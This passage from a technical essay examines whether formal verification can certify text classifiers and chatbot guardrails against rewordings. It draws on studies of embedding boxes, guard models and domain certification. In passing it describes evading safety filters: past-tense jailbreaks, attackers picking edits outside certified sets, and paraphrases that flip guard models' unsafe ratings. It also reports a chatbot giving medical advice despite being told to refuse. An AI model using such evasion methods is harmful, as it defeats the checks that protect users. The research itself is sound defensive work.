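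*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* uses the term more broadly, to mean the difference between a requirement about the real problem and a requirement about a network's input numbers. Software can translate one requirement into the other when the inputs are rescaled speeds, but not when they represent sentences, because nobody can formally state the requirement about meaning.

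*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a ball around one sentence's embedding may contain no other valid sentence. A proof over that ball would be correct, but it would provide no more information about valid sentences than running the classifier once on the original. Verification can also fail for no practical reason, because a single point with the wrong label defeats the proof even if no sentence has that embedding.

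Casadio and colleagues report two figures for each kind of box. **Verifiability** is the share of boxes for which the proof succeeds. **Generalisability** is the share of unseen rewordings whose embeddings fall inside at least one box. Subtracting generalisability from 100% estimates the share of rewordings that the boxes miss. This estimate is pooled over the whole class, because a rewording of one question counts as covered if it falls in another question's box.

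### Small boxes, large boxes and fitted boxes

The table shows results for a classifier with ordinary training and a verifier called ERAN.

| Texts | How the boxes were drawn | Boxes verified | Rewordings inside a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Margin of 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | Margin of 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | Around word-level edits | 1.80% | 47.67% |
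| Medical queries | Margin of 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical queries | Margin of 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical queries | Around generated sentences | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The tiny boxes are easy to verify but nearly useless, since on medical queries they contained only 10 of 11,209 rewordings. A comparison based only on the share of boxes verified would still favor them. The verifier could prove almost nothing about the boxes with the larger margin, which are ten times as wide in each of 30 directions and so have 10^30 times the volume. Casadio and colleagues also drew a single box around all the identity questions and shrank it until it excluded every other question in the collection. This box contained 50.91% of the rewordings, but the verifier could not verify it.

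On medical queries, boxes fitted to edited sentences covered about as many rewordings as the boxes with a 0.05 margin. ERAN verified ten times as many of the fitted boxes, even though their average volume was about 200 times larger, so the shape of a region matters as well as its size. The generated sentences came from Polyjuice, a language model that writes altered versions of a sentence.

The last two columns cannot be combined into one guarantee, because the coverage figures count every box, verified or not. Boxes with a verified share of zero can therefore contain 38.47% of the rewordings. Only about 61 of the 3,400 boxes around word-level edits were verified, so the guarantee covered far fewer than 47.67% of the rewordings.

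### What training and better verifiers added

Some of the failed proofs were the verifier's fault, because ERAN computes only approximate bounds. Marabou, a slower tool, can in principle settle every case. Casadio and colleagues also trained the classifier for robustness by repeatedly searching each box for the point where the classifier did worst and training on that point. On the medical boxes around generated sentences, the two improvements added up:

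| Training | Verifier | Boxes verified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ERAN | 50.09% |
| Ordinary | Marabou | 61.57% |
| Robust | ERAN | 57.36% |
| Robust | Marabou | 82.24% |
| Robust | α,β-CROWN | 88.41% |

The robot questions remained harder. For the boxes around word-level edits, the verified share rose from 1.80% to 11.69% with Marabou and to 45.12% with robust training.

Simply adding the edited sentences to the training data lowered Marabou's verified share on the same medical boxes from 61.57% to 38.22%. This is probably another effect of the embedding gap, since extra sentences do little to control the classifier at the points between sentences, which make up nearly all of the box.

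None of these improvements changed the boxes, so they couldn't reduce the share of rewordings that the boxes missed. The medical boxes that were 88.41% verified still contained only 28.74% of the rewordings.

Robust training also led to more false alarms. In a later experiment on robot questions, with boxes built from a wider range of edits, the classifier caught 99% of identity questions after robust training, up from 91%. But the share of flagged questions that were really about identity fell from 96% to 85%. With a larger embedding model, that share fell from 97% to 60%.

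### Wrong sentences in verified boxes

Casadio and colleagues give an example of how a box can admit a sentence of the wrong class. They ask the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase the question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One of its versions, "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If this sentence falls inside a verified box, the classifier is guaranteed to mislabel it as an identity question.

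A box can therefore be formally verified and still contain sentences of the wrong class. Casadio and colleagues call this seemingly paradoxical, but the same thing happens with the certified MNIST model. As with the spam filter, the error does more harm when the certified label is "safe" than when it is "dangerous".

They trace such errors to two assumptions. One is that the embedding model places sentences close together only when their meanings are similar. Later work gives some reason to doubt this. *PTEB* (2025) had language models paraphrase the texts in standard tests of embedding models, and average scores fell on 18 of 20 datasets. This suggests that embedding models rely partly on shared words. Some of the drop may come from poor paraphrases, since human raters found only 70% to 84% of the pairs similar enough in Hausa, Swahili and French.

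The other assumption is that the edits used to build the box preserve the class. Two annotators checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions and judged that 20% and 24% no longer had the right label. Typos and word-level edits did better, with 1% and 5% judged wrong and about 10% unclear. The annotators often disagreed about which sentences had changed class, so these rates are rough.

Casadio and colleagues measure the problem with the **embedding error**, which they define as the share of boxes that contain at least one embedded sentence of another class. They made 40,270 edited versions of questions that are not about robot identity and checked whether any fell inside a verified box. In the worst case, 101 of them fell inside three of the 3,400 boxes, which is an embedding error of 0.09%. They found none on medical queries. They conclude that the problem is real but does not seem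 severe.

That figure is probably too low. The denominator includes all 3,400 boxes, but the numerator apparently includes only verified ones, since the counts differ between classifiers tested on the same boxes. The verifier had proved 21.89% of the boxes, or about 744, and three out of 744 is 0.4%, which is still small.

More seriously, the test looks only for edited versions of other questions, so it would miss the Vicuna example, which began as an identity question. Yet any rewording used to build a box lies inside it by construction. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna for five rewordings of each sentence. If one in five rewordings is wrong, and the errors are independent, then 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, of the boxes contain at least one wrong rewording. If the errors are concentrated in as few boxes as possible, the share is still about 20%. The share among verified boxes could be lower, because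 the proof fails if the classifier labels a wrong rewording correctly. But nobody measured that share, and it could easily be far above 0.09%.

Some of the errors the test found may be mistakes in the data. One verified box contained the sentence "You a chump", which resembles "You a robot" in form. The collection also labels "are robot you you a" as not an identity question because it is ungrammatical, although shuffling the words of a real identity question could produce something very similar.

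### The oracle inside the coverage measure

Generalisability has the same weakness. Calculating it requires rewordings that keep the class, and only an oracle could guarantee that they do. Casadio and colleagues generated theirs automatically and assumed they were valid.

For robot questions, the coverage figures in the first table are based on eleven kinds of edit. Five are typos, such as a doubled letter. The others delete a word, repeat a word, add or remove a negation, swap neighbouring words, or change a verb's tense or number. Many of these edits are harmless. "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is still about robot identity. But deleting a word from "Are you a robot?" can leave "Are you a?", which could be about anything. For medical queries, the paper says negation was left out because it can turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee". But its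 list of the edits behind the medical coverage figure includes negation.

An invalid edit distorts the generalisability measure whether or not it falls inside a box. If it falls outside, it counts as a missed rewording, even though it was correctly left out. An invalid edit inside a box counts as a success, even though the sentence belongs to the wrong class. Maximising generalisability would therefore reward some of the mistakes that the embedding error is supposed to detect.

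The eleven edits also include no paraphrases of whole sentences, so the 47.67% figure is little evidence of whether the boxes contain questions like "Is there a person at the other end?". The later experiment added Vicuna's rewordings. After robust training and filtering, verified boxes contained 21.65% of the edited robot questions and 70.6% of the edited medical queries. But the edits in this test appear to be the ones used to build the boxes. The paper reports 15,530 medical edits both for building the boxes and for the test, and coverage closely follows the share of boxes verified (58.82% and 58.71% before robust training). Each box contains the edits it was built around, so we would expect this match even if the boxes contained no unseen rewordings.

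The filter discarded any edit whose embedding was not similar enough to the original's. It removed a third of Vicuna's rewordings of identity questions but kept 99% of the word-level edits, a category that included negations and deletions. It relied on the same embedding model that determines which sentences fall inside the box, so it cannot independently catch that model's mistakes. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that similarity of meaning cannot be computed effectively, so there is "no hope that a perfect embedding function will ever be defined". This is close to P2, and they respond by asking researchers to publish error rates alongside their proofs.

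### Later uses of the boxes

Boxes of this kind have become a standard test for verification software. Since 2024, an annual competition between verifiers has included safeNLP, a benchmark built with the method of Casadio and colleagues. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the benchmark's edits as meaning-preserving and adds that researchers have not agreed on common benchmarks for text.

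The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when the organisers tightened their rules on counterexamples. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a counterexample must now lie exactly inside the specified region, because even a small tolerance would enlarge the region and could change the right answer. Under this rule, the boxes in safeNLP have exact edges, but they may still not contain the right sentences, and a counterexample earns full points even if no sentence has that embedding.

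Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied rotated boxes to guardrail classifiers, which screen messages to a chatbot for harmful content. Instead of drawing a box around each sentence, they drew one around the embeddings of thousands of harmful prompts, taken from the classifier's own last hidden layer. Only one step remains after that layer, a weighted sum, so the proof is short. If the weights are w_i, the constant is b, and each number lies between l_i and u_i, the lowest possible score in the box is

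b + Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i).

If that score is above the threshold for "harmful", the whole box is verified. None of their boxes was verified for any of three classifiers. Some of the harmful prompts used to build the boxes scored far below the threshold, and a box that contains a misclassified prompt can never be verified. The calculation also finds the worst point in each box, but nobody can turn that point back into a prompt for the developers to examine.

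Before attempting the proofs, Kezins and colleagues tested how well the boxes described harmful content, using 100 harmful and 100 benign held-out prompts. For the largest classifier, based on Llama-3.1-8B, the single box contained 23% of the harmful prompts. It correctly excluded 89% of the benign prompts, a share they call precision. Splitting the region into several smaller boxes raised the share of harmful prompts contained to at most 28% and lowered precision to about 64%. The boxes were therefore much less accurate at identifying harmful content than the classifier they were supposed to check, which labelled 98.5% of the test prompts correctly.

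## Claiming less than full preservation of meaning

A defender of certificates can accept P2 and P3 but deny P1, the demand for an exact match with the meaning-preserving edits. They can instead offer a weaker guarantee than the same answer for every rewording. The guarantee might cover only edits that are certain to be safe. It might rest on general rules that people approve once, instead of judging each edit. Or it might concern only the program's output, so that the meaning of the input doesn't matter.

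### Narrow sets of safe edits

A guarantee can be useful even if it covers only edits that are safe in almost any context, such as doubling spaces or swapping British and American spellings. If a company certifies its spam filter over this set of edits, nobody can get a blocked message accepted by using them alone. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) similarly defends norm balls for images as a minimal requirement where security matters.

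A designer can also join several such sets. If f returns the original label for every text in each set, it does so for every text in the joined set. The joined set contains no wrong edits if the separate sets contain none, and joining sets cannot raise the missed share. In the earlier example, "The movie was good" had six rewordings, and a synonym list without the mistaken "kind" covers three of them. A second set, made by rearranging the sentence, could cover "It was a good movie" and "The movie was a good one". Together the two sets miss only "Good movie", so the missed share falls from 50% to 17%.

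However, joining the sets leaves out texts that combine both kinds of edit. "It was a good film" takes both a synonym and a rearrangement, so it is in neither set. Three synonyms and two rearrangements give five texts if a writer may use only one kind of edit, but eleven if the writer may also combine them. A long text offers many edits of each kind, so the combinations far outnumber the texts made with only one kind.

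Both certificates must also apply to the same model. The method of Huang and colleagues certifies a classifier that votes over copies of a text with randomly deleted words. A method that alters the copies differently produces a different classifier, which may give different answers, so one cannot simply add its certificates to the first. In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have combined certificates only for the ℓ2 norm. They expect that wider coverage may need new methods, and that the added protection will have to be weighed against the extra computation that several certificates require.

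### Choosing from what the set leaves out

The value of a guarantee over a narrow set of edits depends on who makes the edits. If customers make typing errors at random and the set covers 60% of those errors, the guarantee applies 60% of the time. But an attacker can choose edits outside the set. If a text has a million rewordings and the set leaves out 1% of them, the guarantee doesn't cover 10,000 rewordings, and the attacker needs only one of these to work.

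A successful attack can be easy to find. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, cite one that got past the safeguards of most leading models of the time merely by putting harmful requests into the past tense. They add that people found weaknesses like this by hand, after automatic attacks had missed them.

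Cullen and colleagues calculate how much protection a certificate loses when the attacker measures changes differently. If an image has d pixels, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ ball with a radius of only r/√d. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, √d is 28, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.4 protects against a change of only 0.05 to every pixel. The mismatch can be worse for text, where a set that allows many word replacements may exclude the insertion of a single word.

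Certificates have another weakness once a filter is in use. In a test, the researcher knows the true label of each original text, but a filter in use receives only the message that arrives, which a spammer may already have altered. If the filter wrongly accepts that message, a certificate computed around it guarantees that the filter will accept its neighbours too. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the existence of a certificate does not show whether someone has tampered with the input. They also warn that certificates help attackers by revealing where not to search, and recommend showing them only to trusted people.

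Their main concern is that people will read too much into the word "certified". A company that believes its model is provably robust may neglect other protections, and the certificate then provides what they call "security theater". They accept that a partial guarantee is still an improvement, but think false confidence is a likely result. They offer no evidence about how companies interpret certificates, and call for research on it.

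More careful wording would largely answer this concern. "The label stays the same under any six inserted, deleted or replaced words" is a precise claim that few readers would mistake for general protection. But however the company describes the set, it leaves out the same texts, and an attacker is free to choose one of them.

### When one error costs more than the other

A set that is too broad is acceptable for a filter that must catch every medical question. Casadio and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give medical advice. Missing a medical question may harm the user, while blocking a harmless question is only an inconvenience. They compare this to a self-driving car, for which reading a 20 mph sign as 60 is much worse than the reverse.

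They therefore verify regions only for the class that the filter must catch. The filter flags everything inside a verified region, so it cannot miss a medical question there, and the only possible error is refusing a non-medical sentence unnecessarily. For this purpose, S(x) must contain M(x) but need not equal it, which is a weaker requirement than P1.

The set of all texts trivially meets the weaker demand, but a filter certified over that set would flag everything. The designer must also limit false alarms, which again requires a judgement about content. "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" contains an obviously medical word, "painkillers". Without that word, it is still a medical question if the user is holding tablets, but a simple rule broad enough to catch it would also catch many questions about food.

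In Casadio and colleagues' experiments, extra caution lowered precision much less on medical questions than on the robot questions. Robust training raised the share of medical questions that the filter caught from 93.3% to 97.4%, while precision, the share of flagged questions that were really medical, fell from 95.2% to 93.4%. They also tried doing without a filter, by instructing the chatbot Vicuna to answer every medical question with a fixed refusal. Vicuna did so for only 70% of them and sometimes went on to give medical advice after the refusal.

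The sets in this study were mostly too narrow. The medical boxes with the highest verified share left out about 71% of the rewordings. For a filter of this kind, missing a question is worse than catching an extra one, which can justify a set that is too broad but not one that is too narrow.

### Rules that people approve once

People can save a great deal of work by judging rules instead of individual edits. An early method of this kind, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, searched for bugs in language models. As *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) summarises it, the method worked like this:

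1. Generate paraphrases of a sentence that the model handles correctly, until one changes the model's answer or the paraphrases drift too far from the original.
2. Turn each successful paraphrase into general rules, such as replacing "what" with "which" before a noun.
3. Discard rules that do not preserve meaning, then select a small collection that causes many errors without overlapping much.
4. Ask a person which of the remaining rules reveal real bugs.

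La Malfa and Kwiatkowska define robustness in terms of such rules:

- Their **oracle** is always right, as usual, and also rejects any text to which the task does not apply. An oracle for film reviews would reject a risotto recipe.
- A **linguistic rule** R turns a text s into a set of new texts S′, none of which the oracle rejects.
- A model has **local semantic robustness** for R and s if its average performance on S′ is at most a small amount τ below its usual performance p. In symbols, E[p′] ≥ p − τ, where p′ is its performance on the new texts.
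- A model has **semantic robustness** for R if this holds for every text in a test set.

The definition of a rule allows the new texts to differ from the original in meaning and even in label. The main example, shallow negation, reverses the label. It turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" or "it is false that the movie is good", but never stacks one negation on another. To pass, a model must give the new texts the reversed label, so a model that ignores "not" fails.

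To test models, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska wrote sentence templates with fixed labels and filled the gaps from word lists. One template, labelled "positive", reads "This [genre] movie is not [very] [bad]". They trained 20 small networks of each of four types on short film reviews, then on sentences with negation that other researchers had collected. They also tested the much larger language model BERT.

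| Model | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Accuracy on negation templates | The same after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 89.9% | 40.3% | 40.6% |
| Convolutional | 90.8% | 40.3% | 42.5% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 91.0% | 47.7% | 63.9% |
| Self-attention | 89.6% | 47.9% | 59.5% |
| BERT | 90% | 79.3% | not tested |

All five kinds of model do about equally well on ordinary reviews, but the small networks do worse than chance on negation. Extra training helped only two of the four types, and only when La Malfa and Kwiatkowska gave the added sentences 750 times their normal weight. A weight of 500 had no effect, and a weight of 1,000 or more removed the gain.

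They also trained networks with interval bound propagation, the method that Jia and colleagues used for their certificates, at radii of 0.001 and 0.01. On the negation templates, the fully connected networks scored 38.5% or 42.5%, depending on the radius, compared with 40.3% after ordinary training. The convolutional networks improved from 37.5% to as much as 49.5%, which is still no better than chance. This is a weak test of certified training because the embedding space was about 3.17 across, so regions this small may have contained no words besides the originals.

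### Averages and exceptions

Semantic robustness concerns average performance, so it allows individual failures. Suppose a model labels 90% of ordinary texts correctly and τ is 5 percentage points. If a rule produces 1,000 new texts, the model can mislabel 150 of them and still count as robust. That may be acceptable when ordinary users write the texts, but an attacker can look for one of the 150.

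A stricter version is to run the model on all 1,000 sentences and check every answer, which is possible because the gaps in a template have a limited number of fillings. This gives a complete guarantee for those sentences without verification software. The guarantee still depends on the labels, and a person approved the label for the template, not for each sentence.

The negation templates show how such an approval can be wrong. "This thriller movie is not bad" is mild praise. "This thriller movie is not extremely bad" comes from the same template and is also labeled "positive", but a reader could easily take it to mean that the film is fairly bad. Another template puts "It is false that" in front of "this comedy movie is extremely good" and labels the result "negative", although a film can be good without being extremely good. A model's low confidence on these sentences may therefore reflect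 their meaning better than the templates' labels do.

Rules for rewording have similar exceptions. Replacing "what" with "which" works in "What film did you see?" but not in "What nonsense!". Under La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's definition, a rule is not a linguistic rule if it produces even one text that the oracle rejects. Only an oracle could confirm that a rule has no exceptions, and La Malfa and Kwiatkowska acknowledge that people would have to serve as the oracle.

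People can check a sample of the edits a rule produces, but the sample may miss wrong ones. In the study by Casadio and colleagues, two annotators examined 80 medical queries altered by typos and simple word-level rules, a sample that excluded negation. Neither found a wrong label, though one was unsure about 10% of the edits and the other about 2.5%. If the 80 edits were a random sample and the unsure cases were all correctly labelled, the true error rate is below 3.7% with 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks without finding an error. Even then, a few wrong edits could remain, and a certificate would cover those too.

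Only rules that work in any context, such as doubling a space, have no exceptions, and those rules produce the narrow sets already described.

### Promises about the output alone

Rando and colleagues explain why research on images needed norm balls at all. The right answer depended on the input, so researchers had to exclude changes such as replacing a cat with a dog. Preventing a chatbot from producing harmful text is different, because it should not do so whatever the user writes. If H is the set of harmful outputs, the guarantee is

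for every x, f(x) ∉ H.

This statement contains no perturbation set. It covers every rewording of every request, so nobody has to decide whether two requests mean the same thing. Rando and colleagues report that, for this reason, some researchers consider preventing harmful output easier than achieving image robustness.

The difficulty is now deciding which outputs belong to H. If a program could do this exactly, a developer would hardly need to verify the model, because they could run the program on each output and replace the harmful ones with a refusal. The guarantee would then hold no matter how the model behaved. But harm depends on meaning. "Mix bleach with ammonia" is dangerous advice, while "Never mix bleach with ammonia" is a useful warning. An exact test for H would have to distinguish such cases, so the guarantee still requires an oracle, now to judge harm.

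Researchers first tried to recognise harmful output by searching for particular phrases, and later asked language models to judge it. Rando and colleagues call the later method circular, since it uses one language model to define what another must not do. They list several consequences. Judges are less reliable than people, and many count any answer that is not a refusal as harmful. Attackers can fool the judge as well as the model. A defence that resembles the judge can also score nearly perfectly without being effective. Suppose 500 attacks produce harmful text and the judge recognises 400 of them. A defence that uses the same judge as its filter blocks those 400, so the measured failure rate is zero even though 100 harmful outputs get through.

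Human judges do not fully solve the problem. Rando and colleagues point out that most people cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Schwinn and colleagues add that views of harm vary with culture and personal values.

Harm can also depend on more than a single output. If a user asks the chatbot to repeat a harmful passage, the output belongs to H, but the user learns nothing new. A user can also split a dangerous question into several innocent ones and combine the answers, which are harmful together even though each one is outside H.

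Schwinn and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue narrower, measurable goals, such as preventing a model from using slurs or revealing a secret key. A program can search for listed slurs or the exact characters of a key, so a simple filter could enforce either rule for every prompt. But a model could still reveal the key by spelling it backwards, or insult someone without using a listed word. Schwinn and colleagues also raise the objection that success on simplified problems can create a false sense of security.

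### A bound for every prompt

A less ambitious promise about the output is that the chatbot will stay on topic. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove limits on how likely a chatbot is to produce a given off-topic text, and the limits hold for every possible prompt. Their ideal would be an oracle that generates on-topic text and never anything forbidden. Since no such oracle exists, they train a small language model, the guide, only on text about the permitted topic. The system then works as follows:

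1. A large language model writes an answer y to the user's prompt.
2. The system compares the probability that the large model gave to y with the probability G(y) that the guide gives it. The guide never sees the prompt.
3. If the first probability is at most 2^(kN) times the second, where N is the length of y and k is a chosen threshold, the system returns y.
4. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in total, and then declines to answer.

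In a single attempt, the system can return y only if the large model's probability for y is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so the system's chance of returning y cannot exceed that bound. With T attempts, the bound is T times as large. No prompt can raise G(y), because the guide doesn't take the prompt as input.

Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions, with a guide about one-fortieth the size of the large model. They set the threshold so that the system had at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing any given text in a collection of off-topic answers. The system then rejected 15% of genuine medical answers, and its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a limit of 1 in 10 billion, the score fell to 47.7%.

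These limits apply to each text separately. Nobody can list all off-topic texts, and if 100,000 of them each had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chatbot would be certain to produce one. The result is therefore strong evidence about the texts in the collection, but it does not prove that the chatbot will stay on topic.

The proof holds even if the guide is poor, but how useful it is depends on how well the guide recognises the topic. A small guide can tell medicine from geography, but Emde and colleagues say that it usually cannot distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. It could therefore stop a medical chatbot from discussing tax fraud, but not from giving bad medical advice. Because the guide ignores the prompt, one built for a tax chatbot may accept "once a year" as an answer to a question about showering as well as to one about tax returns.

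### Identical tokens

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) considers an attacker who may alter up to k of a model's training examples in any way but leaves the user's prompt alone. This limit reflects how much data the attacker can reach, so nobody has to decide whether an altered example means the same as the original.

The first property, stability, requires every token (a word or a piece of one) of the reply to stay the same. Checking whether two tokens are identical needs no oracle. This strictness suits some texts, such as laboratory instructions where 2.3 grams must not become 2.2, but it is excessive for most. If cleaning advice begins with "To" instead of "You", stability fails even if the advice is just as good.

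Their second property, validity, requires only that the reply not belong to a predefined harmful set. The wording of a reply that recommends cleaning with bleach and water could then change freely, as long as the reply did not end up recommending mixing bleach with ammonia.

To certify either property, they divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on every token. Changing one training example can therefore affect only one model's vote. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word, with nine for "You", eight for "To" and three for "Use". A single altered example could switch a vote from "You" to "To" and change the result, so the word is not stable. But if the harmful reply begins with a word that received no votes, an attacker who switches five votes to it still cannot make it win, because "You" or "To" will have at least six.

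In tests with 20 models, the best method for stability gave one language model a guarantee that reached about eight tokens into the reply when the attacker could alter one training example, and less than one token when the attacker could alter nine. The validity guarantee reached much further, to 21 and 9 tokens respectively, under slightly different settings.

The longer reach of validity depends on knowing which replies are harmful. In this experiment, Ghitu and Wicker used one unsafe reply for each prompt. A guarantee against "mix bleach with ammonia" does not rule out "combine ammonia and bleach", and listing every harmful wording would again require an oracle.

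The set of harmful outputs can be defined exactly when the model chooses from a fixed list. Ghitu and Wicker also tested a program that decides which of 150 software tools to use, and counted every other valid tool call as harmful. With 500 models trained on 50,000 examples, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples to change the choice in the median test case. The program picked the right tool only 67% of the time, so some of these guarantees apply to a wrong choice. Running the models one after another took 150 seconds per answer, versus 0.3 seconds for a single model.

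### Which guarantees escape

A guarantee avoids the dilemma if a program can decide exactly what the guarantee covers and the user wants no more than that. The table shows whether each of the main proposals meets both conditions.

| Guarantee | Needs an oracle? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Same label under edits that are safe in any context | No | Nearly all real rewordings, which remain open to an attacker |
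| A filter flags everything in a deliberately broad set | Yes, to show that the set misses nothing and to limit false alarms | Some harmless questions |
| Right answers on average under an approved rule | Yes, to confirm that the rule has no exceptions | Protection in the worst case |
| No harmful output for any prompt | Yes, to define harm | A definition that a program can check |
| No output that contains a listed word or string | No | Protection against the same content in another form |
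| A low probability for each listed off-topic text, for any prompt | No | Unlisted texts, the context of the question and some good answers |
| Identical tokens after changes to the training data | No | Harmless differences in wording, and any protection against altered prompts |
| The same choice from a fixed menu after changes to the training data | No | Free-form text, and any protection against altered prompts |

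Guarantees that need no oracle can be useful, especially for menus, exact strings and measured quantities, but none of them ensures that a model will treat two differently worded requests alike because they mean the same thing.

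## Using a stronger model as the judge of meaning

Large language models can judge whether two texts mean the same thing. A developer could therefore use one to define the perturbation set S(x) as every rewording of x that the model classifies as having the same meaning. This would remove the need for word lists and radii.

Under P2, judging meaning exactly is at least as hard as the certified model's own task, but the developer may have enough computing power to run a judge that is up to it. The model to be certified is often small. The classifiers that Casadio and colleagues verified read only 30 numbers per sentence. The judge can be far larger because its comparisons are made only once, before the classifier goes into use. With 10,000 test messages and 100 candidate rewordings of each, it has to make a million comparisons, and a busy spam filter handles more messages than that in a day.

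Anyone who gives this reply accepts P2, but still needs a judge that is accurate enough and a way to prove something about the set that the judge defines.

### Paraphrases for guard models

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used a model judge to build sets of rewordings, though for testing and training and not for certificates. They studied six guard models, which read a chatbot's reply and return the probability that it is safe. The guards had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. The procedure had four steps:

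1. Qwen 1.5 4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection used in research on hate speech.
2. The same model rewrites each reply several times, under the instruction to preserve its meaning and tone.
3. The same model then acts as the judge. It reads each pair and answers "yes" or "no", under the instruction to be strict and to watch for negations. Rewordings that receive a "no" drop out.
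4. A guard scores the original reply and the remaining rewordings. The reply counts as flipped if at least one rewording falls on the other side of 0.5.

When the replies were reworded, the guards flipped fewer than 1% of their confident safe ratings but 36% to 75% of their confident unsafe ratings, depending on the guard. Flips from unsafe to safe are the dangerous ones, because the guard then accepts a harmful reply. The unsafe groups were probably small, since figures such as 75.00% and 35.71% match 3 out of 4 and 5 out of 14.

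Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to be consistent. For each set of rewordings, they computed one target score and adjusted the guard so that every score in the set moved towards it. Using the average score as the target reduced flips, but partly by pushing all scores towards "safe", and accuracy on a separate safety benchmark fell. A target that usually leans towards the less safe scores in the set worked better. Average flip rates fell from 28–51% to 7–25%. Accuracy rose by one to three percentage points for five guards and barely changed for the sixth.

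The repair only partly carried over to styles the guards had not seen in training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Flips became rarer for all six guards among replies confidently rated unsafe. Among replies confidently rated safe, flips became more common for three guards, and the larger Granite Guardian model's flip rate rose from 19% to 27%.

The number of original flips counted as mistakes depends on the judge's accuracy. The main text reports precision of over 90% on very similar pairs, but the appendix is less reassuring. Pinneri and Louizos tested the judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and counted ratings of at least 4 as the same meaning. The judge was right in 64% of its "yes" answers and found 57% of the equivalent pairs. Accepting only answers given with at least 98% confidence raised precision to 92%, but reduced the share of equivalent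 pairs found to 6.5%.

In one of its own examples, the paper treats "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in", but the paraphrase lets authorised people in. One guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90 between the two sentences. That gap may reflect the real difference in meaning, and consistency training would train the guard to score the sentences alike despite it.

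The study is also a weak test of the reply, because the judge was smaller than three of the six guards and judged its own rewordings. *perturber* has a better setup, with a separate judge that is larger than the rewriting model. It also measures how much each text has changed on the surface, since a judge could approve nearly identical texts without really checking them. Its judge accepted every formatting change but only 74% of the word-level changes.

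### How well judges agree with people

Reported agreement between models and people varies widely, partly because the questions differ. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a model judged whether two requests to edit a text would lead to the same edit, and a person agreed with it on 93 of 100 pairs. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), models sorted sets of five answers by meaning and gave each set a score. Their scores matched those of two experts exactly in 66% of cases and came within one point in 91%. A judge with 72 billion parameters agreed with the experts about as well as one with 7 billion. Earlier models did worse on the broad test in *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), where the best prompt had an average error of 20.9%. In some cases, every prompt failed when a sentence was simply put into the passive.

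High agreement is easy to reach when most pairs are plainly the same or different in meaning. But a perturbation set depends on the hard pairs, in which a small edit changes the meaning. Two studies from 2026 measured how judges handle such edits.

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) needed edits that change only one attribute of a text, such as a person's gender or the presence of a "not". Two model judges checked every edit. On restaurant reviews, the better judge agreed with the majority of five human workers on 92% of pairs of original and edited reviews, about as often as a single worker agreed with the other four. The other judge agreed with the majority on only 77% to 84% of pairs, mostly because it reported changes that the workers did not.

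Klein then took edits that both judges had accepted, planted one known error in each, and submitted them again. Each figure in the table comes from 50 edits per collection of texts.

| Planted error | Share that both judges still accepted |
|---|---|
| A different occupation | 0% |
| A reversed opinion | 6–8% |
| A stronger or weaker opinion | 16–18% |
| A different minor fact | 52–88% |

The last row overstates the problem, because Klein's rule is designed to allow minor changes and some of the planted changes were trivial. Most of the accepted reversals changed one aspect of a mixed review but not the overall opinion. But the figures also depend on having two judges, since one of them alone accepted 58% to 68% of the changes in strength. Whether a minor fact matters depends on the guarantee. For example, changing a review to say the battery lasts two days instead of three would matter for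 a guarantee about meaning, but not for one about sentiment.

Stronger models do not settle the borderline cases either. Klein had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 reread 100 accepted edits and label each one as fine, unnatural or wrong. The two models agreed on 73. Of the edits that added or removed a negation, they rated 12% to 22% as wrong, including one that changed "one-of-a-kind" to "not ordinary".

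In the other study, *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges notice exaggeration. They made small edits to scientific claims, such as removing "may" from a statement that a method may improve performance. Three people confirmed which edits made a claim go further than its evidence. Seven model judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it on only 32% of the edits that should have changed it. The best judge reached 56%, and the average for removed hedges was 21%. These judges were mostly small, cheap models, and they graded claims for exaggeration, which may be harder than deciding whether two texts mean the same. Still, the result shows that steadiness under harmless edits is poor evidence of a judge's accuracy, since a judge that always answers "same meaning" would also be perfectly steady.

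In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on four benchmarks and also found that none was reliable on all four.

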